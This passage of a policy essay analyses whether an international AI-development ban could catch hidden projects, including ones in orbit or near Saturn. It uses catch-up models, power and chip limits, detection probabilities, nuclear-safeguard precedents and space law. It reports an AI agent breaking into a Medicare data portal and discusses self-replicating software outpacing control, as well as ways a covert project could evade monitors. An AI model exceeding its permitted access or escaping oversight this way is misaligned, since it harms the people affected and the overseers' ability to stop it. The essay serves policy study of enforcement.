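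None of these numbers comes from measurements of real countries. Gan took the 6-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and worked backwards to find how much knowledge must be spreading. The decline in catch-up time depends less on such guesses than its starting value does. When Gan doubled the time from Automated Coder to top-expert AI to 36 months, the catch-up time after two years rose from 5.7 months to 5.8.

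Gan's follower only has to reach the level at which the leader stopped, which may be well short of the danger threshold that a hidden project has to reach. If the world halted just below the threshold, the catch-up time would be nearly all of P, but if it halted much earlier, the project would have a lot of work left after catching up, with nobody ahead to learn from.

The follower is also a whole country with a growing stock of chips, whereas an isolated project might never get more than it started with. The catch-up time would then stay roughly constant, unless the project could keep diverting chips from the legal supply. Diversion could matter a great deal under *AI 2040*, in which the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. Diverting 0.25% of them would give the project 150 million, three-quarters of what the whole world had in 2029. If a ban allows computing to grow, chip tracking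 therefore has to improve every year, or P will fall.

### AI that speeds up its own research

Most alarmingly, P could be short even with few chips. Once AI can do AI research, a better model speeds up the research, which produces a still better model. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the means to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

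*AI 2040* illustrates how steep the increase might be. In its scenario, if the companies race at full speed, Automated Coder arrives in early 2030, and AI software research is then 5 times as fast as in 2026. It is 25 times as fast by the middle of 2030 and 250 times as fast by the end of the year, when AI overtakes top human experts. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031, with research 10,000 times as fast. Gan assumes a milder increase, with research at the top-expert level 10 times as productive as at Automated Coder on the same chips. A company that takes 18 months over the whole distance still covers the second half in the last 3 months.

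Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied how far this could go through better software alone. If doubling the total research effort a developer has ever put in makes its software more than twice as efficient, each improvement arrives sooner than the one before, and progress accelerates without any new chips. Progress slows down if the gain is smaller. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimated about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

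The main objection is that research requires experiments, which need chips. Suppose a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the research would go only 10 times as fast. To go 250 times as fast, the project would have to spend less than 0.4% of its original time waiting. Part of the speed-up in *AI 2040* comes from more chips in 2030 than in 2026, but the rest requires AI to get much more out of each experiment.

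Very capable AI researchers might be able to make up for a shortage of chips. They could choose their experiments better, test ideas on smaller models and notice mistakes before wasting a run. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. But some improvements work only on very large models, and discovering these takes a lot of computing power. The square-root rule is a compromise that treats extra chips as useful but not essential.

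The objection applies more strongly to a hidden project than to a large company. If each compressed copy of a trillion-weight model needs 16 H100s, a project with 500,000 chips could run about 31,000 copies, each working on several tasks at once, while a project with 1,000 chips could run about 60. Either group would be a capable research staff, but the chips running it would not be available for experiments. Forethought's estimates are for a developer that already has a frontier company's computing power, so enforcers should not assume that a small project could accelerate as quickly.

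### Three values of P

The number of chips and the starting point can be combined in one estimate. Because research in Gan's model speeds up as AI improves, a project spends most of its time near the beginning. If it has already covered a fraction F of the distance from Automated Coder to top-expert AI, the share of the work still to do is:

(10^−F − 0.1) ÷ 0.9

This is 24% at the halfway point and only 3% when the project is nine-tenths of the way there. Multiplying by the 19 years and 7.6 years calculated above gives the following times, for a project that has a fixed stock of chips and learns nothing from outside:

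| Model the project starts with | 500,000 chips | 3 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 19 years | 7.6 years |
| Halfway to top-expert AI | 4.5 years | 22 months |
| Nine-tenths of the way | 6 months | 2.6 months |

The table is a rough guide because it depends on the square-root rule, Gan's tenfold increase in research productivity, and a guess that the leading company would have 25 million chips for research. But it shows that the starting model can matter more than the number of chips. Having six times as many chips makes the project about two and a half times as fast, while starting at the halfway point makes it four times as fast. Three values of P cover most of this range.

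**P = 10 years** would be about right for a project that starts from an Automated Coder and has 1.7 million chips, close to *AI 2040*'s middle estimate of what China could divert. A smaller project could finish as quickly with help from leaked research. P would be this long only if the ban began before AI could do much of its own research and kept both chips and better algorithms scarce. The project would probably need replacement chips, since many of the originals might not last ten years. This is the most likely of the three values if governments acted early and enforced the ban well.

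**P = 18 months** is a sensible value if the ban came fairly late, if it let the world's stock of chips grow very large, or if much better algorithms had leaked. A leading company at full speed might take this long from Automated Coder, but it would keep buying chips throughout. A hidden project with a fixed stock would need about 77 million chips to take the same time. That many would be almost impossible to hide in 2029, but would be only 0.13% of the world's chips in the 2034 of *AI 2040*. With a copy of a model halfway to top-expert AI, the project would need only about 4.5 million.

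**For P to be 3 months**, the project would have to begin very close to the threshold, for example with 3 million chips and a stolen model nine-tenths of the way to top-expert AI. That could happen if governments agreed to stop only at the last moment, after companies had already built such models. The project could begin further back if AI can improve its own software as quickly as Forethought's higher estimates suggest, with little need for extra chips. In either case, enforcers would struggle even on Earth. In the earlier example they took 5 months to find the project, and this one would have crossed the threshold 2 months before that.

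## How distance from Earth slows the project

The three values of P are for a project on Earth, which can draw power from a grid and replace a broken chip within days. A project elsewhere would have to bring its own power supply and spare parts, or find them there. Nobody has yet run a large AI cluster away from Earth, so the best evidence comes from satellites that companies are starting to put into Earth orbit.

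### Computing in orbit in 2026

SpaceX has the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses satellites' radio frequencies, approved the company's request to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. They would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit between 500 and 1,002 km up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The licence requires SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and all of them by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Elon Musk aims to go much faster, with the first launches in early 2027 and 10 gigawatts of computing in orbit by the end of that year (Vasin, 2026, *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»*).

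Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX eventually wants to add 100 gigawatts a year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually, but regulators have so far approved or cleared only about 145 a year for Starship, its reusable heavy rocket. Canales used to work for Viasat, a rival that asked the FCC to refuse the licence, but these launch figures come from SpaceX and regulators. Even 145 launches could carry roughly half a gigawatt of computing. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its server, networking and cooling, so half a gigawatt would run about 360,000 of them, not far short of the 500,000 in *AI 2040*'s hidden project.

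Very little computing power is in orbit. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reports that Google's four-chip Suncatcher satellite returned its first answer from an AI model in late October. China has more hardware in orbit. The 12 satellites of its Three-Body constellation can together perform 5 × 10^15 operations per second, about as many as five H100s. China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) describes them as the world's largest space-computing constellation. MIRI's draft, with its limit of 16 H100s, would leave the whole constellation unsupervised.

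The Chinese plans are growing, however. Zhejiang Lab, which leads Three-Body, wants about 1,000 satellites by 2032. Another developer, ADA Space, launched eight in October 2026 to test AI training in orbit, laser links and a 10-kilowatt liquid cooling system. A system of that size could cool about seven H100s. ADA Space plans to have 2,800 satellites, including 400 for training (Deng, 2026, *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*).

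### What orbital data centres need

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) is the most detailed public study of whether computing in space makes sense. Its conclusion depends mostly on the price of launching a kilogram into orbit.

| Launch price per kg | Result in Forethought's model |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | Roughly the price in early 2026, far too high to compete |
| $250 | Solar power in orbit costs the same as round-the-clock off-grid solar power on Earth |
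| $100 | A whole data centre costs about the same in orbit as on Earth |
| $50 | Power in orbit is cheaper than any source on Earth |

At $100, a gigawatt of computing for five years would cost $35.0 billion in orbit and $37.6 billion on an ordinary grid. To reach that price, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship booster and upper stage about ten times. Since May, Starship has reached orbit for the first time, on 28 September, and on 14 November the launch tower caught its upper stage for the first time, although the booster came down in the sea, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). SpaceX has not yet shown that it can fly the same upper stage repeatedly. Other analysts are less optimistic than Forethought about the total cost. The four independent cost models that Canales reviewed put computing in orbit at 1.5 to more than 3 times its cost on the ground.

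A hidden project would not need to break even, because its builders would go to space to escape inspectors, not to save on electricity. The launch price would mainly determine how much they could afford to send. The technical problems matter more, since they apply whatever the builders' motives are.

Critics raise cooling more often than any other problem. A vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so a data centre in space has to radiate it as infrared light. The International Space Station's radiators get rid of only about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought calculates that lightweight carbon-fibre panels running at 20–40°C could radiate 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, though nobody has flown any on the scale required. Cooling 1,000 H100s, which produce 1.4 megawatts of heat, would take 108 tonnes of radiators like the station's, or 8 tonnes or less of the carbon-fibre panels. Cooling becomes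 slightly easier far from the Sun. A panel at 20°C emits 770 watts per square metre, but near Earth it absorbs 137 from the Sun and the planet. In the outer solar system it would absorb almost nothing, so it could be about a fifth smaller.

Repairs are a bigger worry, because technicians can replace a dead chip on Earth but not in orbit. Forethought assumes that a data centre in orbit would lose 9% of its computing power each year, or 38% over five years. The rate comes from a cluster of 16,384 H100s that Meta ran on Earth, so nobody knows how well it applies in space. Chips in orbit would escape dust and humidity but receive more radiation, especially at 800 to 1,000 km, where Forethought expects them to start degrading within a year or two even with shielding. SpaceX's licence includes orbits at those heights.

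The links between satellites also slow training. Chips that train a model together must combine their corrections to its weights after each step. For the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, that means moving about 16 trillion bits. Lasers between widely spaced satellites carry at most about 100 gigabits per second, so each exchange would take 160 seconds, and the exchanges in a run of 100,000 steps would take six months in total. Google hopes to reach 1 to 2 terabits per second by flying satellites within about a kilometre of one another, which would cut that total to between 9 and 19 days. Engineers can also make the exchanges less frequent, but this makes training somewhat less efficient.

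Running a finished model in orbit is much easier than training one, because each satellite can answer its own requests. Forethought therefore expects early orbital data centres to run models rather than train the largest ones. Enforcers could not rely on this limit at a site on Mars or an asteroid, because a project there could put all its chips in one building and connect them with ordinary cables, as a data centre on Earth does.

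### Power far from the Sun

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. At Earth's distance it delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and a good solar panel turns about 30% of that into electricity. The area needed to run 1,000 H100s is:

1.4 × 10^6 watts ÷ (1,361 × 0.30) = about 3,400 square metres

That is half a football pitch. Saturn is 9.6 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so a project there would need 92 times the area.

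| Place | Panel area for 1,000 H100s (m²) | Mass of solar array (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | 3,400 | 7 |
| Mars orbit | 8,000 | 17 |
| Ceres (asteroid belt) | 26,000 | 57 |
| Jupiter | 93,000 | 200 |
| Saturn | 315,000 | 680 |
| Neptune | 3.1 million | 6,700 |

The masses are based on the lightest array in Forethought's study, which would produce 189 watts per kilogram near Earth. Arrays like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites would weigh about twice as much for the same power. Both designs use cheaper cells that are 20% efficient, so they would cover more area than the table gives.

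Real panels would probably need more area than the table shows. NASA's Juno spacecraft, which reached Jupiter in 2016, generated about 500 watts there from about 60 square metres of panels. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would need 168,000 square metres, nearly twice the figure in the table. On the surface of Mars or a moon, builders would also need batteries or extra panels to get through the night.

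A nuclear reactor gives the same power at any distance, but today's designs are small. The United States has put only one reactor into orbit, 61 years ago, according to Aviation Week's *Space Nuclear Ambitions Face A Defining Test*. The Soviet Union launched dozens, often to power spy satellites. NASA's Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a spacecraft with a reactor of at least 20 kilowatts, is due to leave for Mars by the end of 2028 (*MIT Technology Review Reports NASA Plans Nuclear-Powered Mars Spacecraft by 2028*, 2026). It would be the first reactor-powered craft to travel between planets, and it passed a major design review in November, according to NASA (2026). NASA is also asking companies to design Lunar Reactor-1, which would supply 20 kilowatts to a Moon base. Jspace News' *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (2026) gives 2030 as the goal for having it ready to launch.

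Running 1,000 H100s would take 70 reactors of that size. NASA requires Lunar Reactor-1 to work for at least five years, so a ten-year project might have to replace all 70 halfway through. Plans to use reactors in space also have a poor record. American governments have started and cancelled several nuclear propulsion programmes over the past 75 years, most recently DRACO in 2025.

Larger reactors would help a great deal. In 2022 NASA set a target of 40 kilowatts from a reactor weighing less than 6 tonnes. Thirty-five of these would power the cluster and weigh up to 210 tonnes, almost the same as the solar array it would need at Jupiter. On these figures, reactors become lighter than solar panels beyond Jupiter. A single large reactor should weigh less than 35 small ones, which would move the crossover closer to the Sun.

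None of this would stop a determined government. Launching 680 tonnes of panels into low Earth orbit would cost about $1 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, or $68 million at $100, not counting the propellant to take them on to Saturn. But a small group that could afford only one 7-tonne array could do much less computing far from the Sun. The array could power 1,000 H100s near Earth, 37 at Jupiter and 11 at Saturn. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 29 days near Earth, 2.1 years at Jupiter and 7.3 years at Saturn.

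### Six-year-old chips

If the trip to Saturn takes six years, the chips will also be six years old when they arrive. This does not count towards P, but it affects how much computing power the project has. If the chips failed at 9% a year throughout the flight, 57% of their original computing power would be left on arrival. The losses might be smaller, since Meta's chips were in heavy use and these could stay switched off, though radiation would still reach them.

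Meanwhile, newer chips would have come out on Earth. Forethought estimates that performance per watt improves 5 to 10 times every few years. A project at Saturn would therefore get at most a fifth as much computing from each kilowatt as one starting on Earth on the same day. Under Gan's square-root rule, its research would be 2.2 to 3.2 times slower for the same power supply.

The project could still run new software, because a radio or laser link could deliver a newer model after the chips had landed. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a dangerous system to a third each year, as in the earlier example, the requirement would fall about 700-fold during a six-year flight, which would more than make up for the older chips.

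The journey also gives enforcers a chance to intervene. At 150 tonnes a flight, Starship would need five launches for the Saturn panels alone, plus more for propellant, and few organisations have rockets of that size. If enforcers recognised the cargo on launch day, the detection delay D would be about minus six years. An enforcement craft that left a month after the chips and travelled at the same speed would arrive a month after them, long before most projects could finish.

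Enforcers lose that head start if the chips travelled legally. Suppose a settlement on Mars imports a declared data centre to run its hospitals and factories, and someone later diverts part of it to forbidden work. Enforcers would know from the launch that the chips existed, but not that anyone would misuse them. The project would also have power and repair staff from its first day. A 1.4-megawatt cluster would use only 0.14% of the output of a settlement's one-gigawatt grid.

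### Hardware made on site

The limits above apply to a project that gets every chip, panel and radiator from Earth. A project that could make its own would avoid most of them. It would not have to launch anything, and its chips would be new when it installed them. It could also replace whatever broke and keep adding panels as long as it had raw materials.

No such industry exists. NASA hopes to build its first Moon base by 2032 (Dinner, 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*), but a base for a few astronauts would be much simpler than a factory. Chips would probably be among the last things settlers learned to make, since even on Earth the most advanced ones depend on a handful of companies. Panels and radiators are simpler, and they make up most of the weight. Servers for 1,000 H100s weigh about 16 tonnes, compared with 680 tonnes for the array at Saturn, so a project that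 brought its chips and made its panels would need to launch very little.

Advanced AI could speed up the building of such factories. If only a system beyond the danger threshold could build them, they would come too late to shorten P, although the system could use them afterwards. If the AI that is legal at the time could build them, settlements across the solar system might have their own panel factories, and a shortage of power would no longer slow a project much.

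### How much longer P becomes

| Factor | Effect on P |
|---|---|
| Weaker sunlight, with a fixed mass of solar panels | About 5 times longer at Jupiter and nearly 10 times at Saturn, compared with Earth orbit |
| Reactors | None from distance itself, but the project can run only as many chips as its reactors can power |
| No repairs | 10 years becomes about 13.5, 18 months becomes about 19, and 3 months hardly changes |
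| Six-year-old chips, with a fixed power supply | 2.2 to 3.2 times longer |
| Slow links between satellites | Up to several months for each large training run, or none if the chips share a building |

The effect of sunlight follows from the square-root rule. A fixed mass of panels gives 1/92 as much power at Saturn, and the square root of 92 is 9.6. The same rule softens the effect of failures, because losing 9% of the computing each year slows research by only 4.6%. If P is the development time in years without failures, the time with them is:

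−ln(1 − 0.047 × P) ÷ 0.047

Failures slow a single long training run more, by the full 9% a year. On 16 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 6.8 years instead of 5. A run that needed 11 years at full capacity would never finish, because a cluster losing 9% of its capacity each year can do only 10.6 years' worth of full-capacity work in total.

These multipliers understate the problem for a large project, because the three values of P assumed far more chips than anyone could easily take to the outer planets (1.7 million in the ten-year case). The next table applies Gan's model to smaller clusters, using the most favourable starting point from the previous section, an AI already nine-tenths of the way to top-expert level. The table does not account for failures.

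| H100-equivalents | Power | Solar array at Saturn | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 680 tonnes | 12 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 6,800 tonnes | 3.8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 68,000 tonnes | 15 months |
| 500,000 | 700 MW | 340,000 tonnes | 6 months |

The International Space Station, the largest structure anyone has assembled in space, weighs about 420 tonnes. An isolated project at Saturn would therefore probably need years even with an excellent stolen model, unless it could make solar panels there or bring much better reactors. This delay is the main way distance helps enforcers.

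It will help them less as chips improve. If performance per watt rises by a factor of 5 to 10 every few years, the power needed for 1,000 H100-equivalents will fall from 1.4 megawatts to between 14 and 56 kilowatts after two such increases. One to three reactors like Lunar Reactor-1 could supply that.

Even now, a project that needs little computing would finish almost as quickly at Saturn as on Earth. Its builders might have found the much more efficient learning algorithm that some researchers expect, or they might receive a nearly finished model from elsewhere and mostly just need to run it. In either case, the project might need only 16 H100s, which use about 22 kilowatts. At Saturn, 11 tonnes of solar panels or one reactor slightly larger than NASA's lunar design could supply that power.

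## How long before enforcers know and decide

A project with only 16 chips near Saturn would be hard to notice, and enforcers can't act until they notice it. The detection delay D is therefore the first thing to subtract from P. No one has yet policed a ban on AI, but nuclear inspectors have worked to detection deadlines since the 1970s. They based those deadlines on how long a violator would need.

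### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. It bases its deadlines on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state already has the workshops, has practised on substitute materials and has built the rest of the bomb, and it excludes transport and final assembly. Conversion time is therefore similar to P, which also starts with the equipment in place.

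The conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals from the IAEA's 2001 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds or unused fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
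| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals help determine how often inspectors visit. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, Larrimore, a retired official who helped write the agency's inspection criteria, recalls that the goals have changed little. The main exception is the goal for used reactor fuel, which the IAEA relaxed from three months to a year for countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work, because it expected to notice if such a country prepared to extract the plutonium. Similarly, enforcers of an AI ban could visit remote sites less often if they tracked chips well enough to notice a shipment.

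Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, thinks the IAEA's deadlines give violators too much time. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), he accepts the estimate that metal can be made into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, since Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. But the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of metal within a month, so a state could finish the parts about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. Even a month would be too short for IAEA staff to report to their board and for the board to go to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. He adds that actual inspections are less frequent than the goals require, because the agency is short of money and its members resist inspections.

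The difficulty remains even if inspectors match the conversion time exactly. In the timing test, setting D equal to P leaves no time for a response, so the test fails unless there is some margin. Nuclear safeguards can live with this to some extent because they also work by deterrence. A government that expects inspectors to expose it may decide not to start. Enforcers who must physically stop a project need a stricter deadline:

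D < P + M − R

### When an alarm comes too late

People who guard nuclear sites already account for response time. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the principle of timely detection, which requires that guards be able to respond in less time than the intruder still needs to finish after the first alarm. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's route where an alarm still gives the guards enough time.

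Suppose an intruder needs 1 minute to cross a fence, 3 to get through a door, 6 to open a vault and 2 to escape, while the guards need 5 minutes to respond. An alarm at the vault door gives the guards 8 minutes, which is enough. An alarm when the intruder leaves the vault gives them only 2, so a better camera there would not help them stop the theft. A stronger fence would not help either if the first alarm were at the vault, because it would delay the intruder before the guards knew to set out.

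The same calculation works for a hidden project. In the example below, the chips take 9 months to reach the site, and the builders take 3 months to install them. Enforcers need 10 months to respond, as in the earlier case of a site 9 months away. The table gives the time left before the danger threshold at each stage.

| Stage | P = 10 years | P = 18 months | P = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips leave Earth | 11 years | 30 months | 15 months |
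| Chips arrive | 10 years 3 months | 21 months | 6 months |
| Work begins | 10 years | 18 months | 3 months |
| Half of P has passed | 5 years | 9 months | 6 weeks |

Enforcers need more than 10 months remaining. If P is 18 months, they can act on evidence that reaches them up to 8 months after the work begins. If P is 3 months, they have to recognise the cargo within 5 months of launch, while it is still on its way.

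Aragon also counts an alarm as a detection only once somebody has assessed it. By the same standard, an unusual reading that nobody has looked at does not shorten D.

### The chance of finding a project in time

Detection is partly a matter of luck, so a single value of D can be misleading. Suppose monitoring turns up proof of a violation at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that *w* months pass without a finding is e^(−mw), so the chance of at least one is:

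chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mw)

Gan uses this formula to work out how much monitoring would deter a country from breaking an agreement to pause AI. In the model, the country can catch up with the frozen leader in 12 months, so *w* is 12, and 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter it. The chance of detection within those 12 months is then 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%, and the average wait for a finding is about 31 months.

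Such weak monitoring is enough because of the rewards Gan assumes. A country scores 2.5 if both sides keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and resumes the race. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating brings an average of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so the country gains nothing by it. Gan chose these scores for illustration, without evidence of how governments value the outcomes.

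A ban that must never fail would need far more monitoring than deterrence does. With only enough monitoring to deter cheating, 68% of the countries that cheated anyway would succeed, and a small group that did not care about punishment might well try. To cut that success rate to 1%, inspectors would need 0.38 findings a month, or one every 2.6 months on average. That is 12 times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, and about seven times the most that either country in Gan's example would agree to pay for.

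Distance shortens the period *w* in which a finding is useful. For enforcers who have to travel, *w* is P + M − R. In the next table, P is 18 months and M is zero.

| Response time R | Time in which a finding is useful | Chance of one at Gan's monitoring rate | Average wait for a finding needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 months | 42% | 3.7 months |
| 10 months | 8 months | 23% | 1.7 months |
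| 16 months | 2 months | 6% | 13 days |

These figures assume that findings are equally likely in every month. In practice, a project would probably leave more evidence while its builders were buying, shipping and installing equipment than after they had started using it.

Gan's deterrent would partly work at a distance, because the response to a finding is to restart AI development at home, which requires no journey. Delays would still shorten the agreement. Both countries would find it worth keeping for 18.9 months if they could respond at once, but for only 14.8 months if responding took a month and 10.9 if it took two. By the same arithmetic, an agreement could not begin if the response took more than about 5 months, so the threat of a 9-month expedition would deter nobody in this model. Threatening to resume the race is a poor substitute, because the ban is meant to prevent that race.

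### Where the evidence would come from

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Covert sites may be difficult to spot, and better methods for training one model across many sites would allow several small sites to replace a large one. The supply chain for chips is easier to watch because it is narrow. At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

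Chips might also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip timed messages, and the speed of its replies would show roughly how far away it was, since no signal can travel faster than light. This should work particularly well against smuggling into space, because a reply from Mars would take at least 6 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for a chip on Earth. The chip would need a secret key that nobody could extract, and Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem.

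A chip that stopped replying would also be a warning, but many chips would stop replying only because they had broken. At the 9% annual failure rate that Forethought took from Meta's cluster, about 18 million of the 200 million chips in *AI 2040* would break each year. Enforcers would probably have to make owners hand in their dead chips.

Scher and Thiergart also favour interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which can reveal almost any kind of violation and have strong precedents in other fields. A remote outpost might offer less of this evidence, because it could have a staff of twenty or none, and anyone who wanted to report it might need to use the project's own transmitter. A telescope might still detect the waste heat from its computers.

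Being close by does not guarantee quick detection. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A message could have reached the government by cable in milliseconds, but the news took about three months, long enough for a project with a P of 3 months to run from start to finish. The breach was not a hidden project, however, and a ban with strict reporting rules might shorten the delay.

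### What light lag changes

Once evidence exists, it can cross the solar system in hours. The table gives the light lag from Earth, the time for a question and its answer, and how long a person on Earth would wait in total while guiding a robot through 500 steps, if each command depended on the result of the last. The Mars figures account for the planet's elliptical orbit.

| Place | One-way light lag | Question and answer | Waiting time for 500 commands |
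|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–45 minutes | 2–16 days |
| Asteroid belt | 9–36 minutes | 18–72 minutes | 6–25 days |
| Jupiter | 35–52 minutes | 1.2–1.7 hours | 24–36 days |
| Saturn | 1.2–1.5 hours | 2.4–2.9 hours | 50–61 days |
| Uranus | 2.5–2.8 hours | 5.0–5.6 hours | 105–117 days |
| Neptune | 4.0–4.3 hours | 8.1–8.6 hours | 168–180 days |

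Even a negotiation would add little time compared with the journey. Ten questions and answers between Earth and Neptune would take up to 3.6 days, less than a thousandth of Voyager 2's 12-year flight there. The five days that MIRI's agreement gives a suspected violator to explain itself would be enough for 13 exchanges. But the talks would be awkward because neither side could interrupt the other or respond quickly to a threat.

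The delays in the last column are more serious. A robot that could search a building in an afternoon under direct control would need about six months at Neptune if it had to wait for instructions from Earth at every step. Enforcers would have to let the robot do most of the search by itself, or send people. A robot that needed only 10 decisions from Earth would wait less than four days in total.

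### Can signals from Earth control anything?

Forrest Landry, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced technology, argues that communication delays would make lasting peace between planets impossible. If people settled Mars, the societies on the two planets and their technologies would gradually grow apart, until neither society could keep track of the weapons the other might have. Each would know only that the other could destroy it without warning, and one would strike first.

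This rests on Landry's more general conclusion that signals between planets can never fully control what happens on them. A small change on a planet can feed on itself and soon become a large one, while any influence from another planet is delayed by the signal's travel time. For a ban, this would mean that Earth could not stop a project on Mars from a distance, however good its monitoring.

One critic pointed out that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, yet Australians showed no wish to attack Britain. Mars is close enough for people, including weapons inspectors, to travel back and forth. Landry replied that technology changed slowly then, and that what matters is how much can change during the delay.

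That reply is sensible, but it weakens the case against controlling AI development from Earth. If a project needs 3 months, exchanging signals with Neptune takes 0.4% of that time, and with Mars 0.03% at most. An order from Earth to cut the power would arrive long before the project could finish, and would stop it if a person or device at the site obeyed. A hidden project usually has no such person or device, so the enforcers must send someone. Most of the delay then comes from the spacecraft's travel time, which Landry's argument about signals does not cover.

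Landry is right about processes that are much faster than the signals. Software that doubled its number of copies every minute would double 45 times during one exchange of signals with Mars at its farthest, turning one copy into 35 trillion if it could find enough computers. Nobody on Earth could react in time to control it. A system beyond the danger threshold might do something similar, which is another reason for enforcers to act before a system crosses that threshold.

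A device already installed at the site could cut the power within milliseconds of detecting forbidden work, whether signals from Earth took 4 minutes or 4 hours to arrive. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* suggests that future embargoes might rely on access keys that expire, instead of naval patrols. If a data centre needed a new key from Earth every month, enforcers could stop it by not sending the next one.

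The essay also argues that legal authority weakens with distance, because the facts can change before an instruction arrives. This is more convincing for a failing airlock than for a training run that lasts months. A slower version of Landry's problem would remain, though, because rules built into a device might not cover a training method that researchers invented ten years later. Someone on Earth would have to keep updating the rules, which they could do by radio.

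### Confirming the evidence and deciding

Before enforcers send an expedition, they need to be fairly sure the project exists. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 5% when it checks whether nuclear material is missing. If enforcers checked 50 settlements every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would get 30 false alarms a year. If a real project appeared once every 20 years, they would get 600 false alarms for each real project.

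A second, independent check with the same error rate would reduce the 30 false alarms to one or two a year. But if the check took a month, it would add a month to D. On Earth the delay is rarely worthwhile, because inspectors can visit the site in two days. Far from Earth a wasted trip is much more expensive, so enforcers have more reason to wait for better evidence but less time to wait.

Enforcers can recover some of this time by launching a craft at the first credible warning, before they have decided what to do. Officials can then examine the evidence and argue about it during the flight, and send their orders by radio. On a 9-month journey, a decision that took 8 months would add nothing to R. Launching at every credible warning would be practical with one or two false alarms a year, but probably not with 30.

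Eight months would be quick by the standards of nuclear diplomacy. Iran imported 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA. As Larrimore recounts, China confirmed the sale in late 2002, about 11 years later. In June 2003, the IAEA's director general told the agency's board that Iran had failed to declare the uranium. The board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council passed its first resolutions on the matter in 2006. The decision took about three years after the report, even though inspectors could easily reach Iran throughout.

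Governments had reasons to go slowly with Iran that might not apply to AI. They disagreed about Iran's intentions, and several wanted to negotiate. A ban could also set its procedures in advance, as MIRI's draft does with deadlines of hours and days. But the draft's consensus rule would still allow a three-year argument, which is twice as long as an 18-month P.

### Who may act in space

Deciding who has the right to intervene could add to the delay. No country can claim any part of space as its territory. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* notes that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules this out even for Earth orbit. So a coalition could not annex the region around Saturn and police it. Legal authority over a spacecraft depends on who launched and operates it.

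Article VI of the treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies and other private groups do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. Enforcers would normally go to that state first, and it could not dismiss a hidden project as a private matter. Article VIII gives the state that registers a spacecraft jurisdiction over the craft and the people on board. That state could order a shutdown or a search on its own authority, perhaps within a day. If it refused, Article VIII would help protect the project, because other states have no general right to board the craft.

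Article XII requires states to open their stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other treaty members, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. Enforcers on a 9-month journey could give notice on the day they left, so the requirement need not delay them, although it would warn the project. The article does not cover a free-floating data centre in orbit. It also gives visitors no clear right to examine what a computer is running, and no right to switch it off.

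Ownership could also be complicated, since one country might register a station that a company from another operates with money from a third. A data centre built by machines on Mars from local materials would be even harder to link to a country, because nobody would have launched it and it might not be on any register. Article VI would still make a state responsible if its citizens or companies ran the site.

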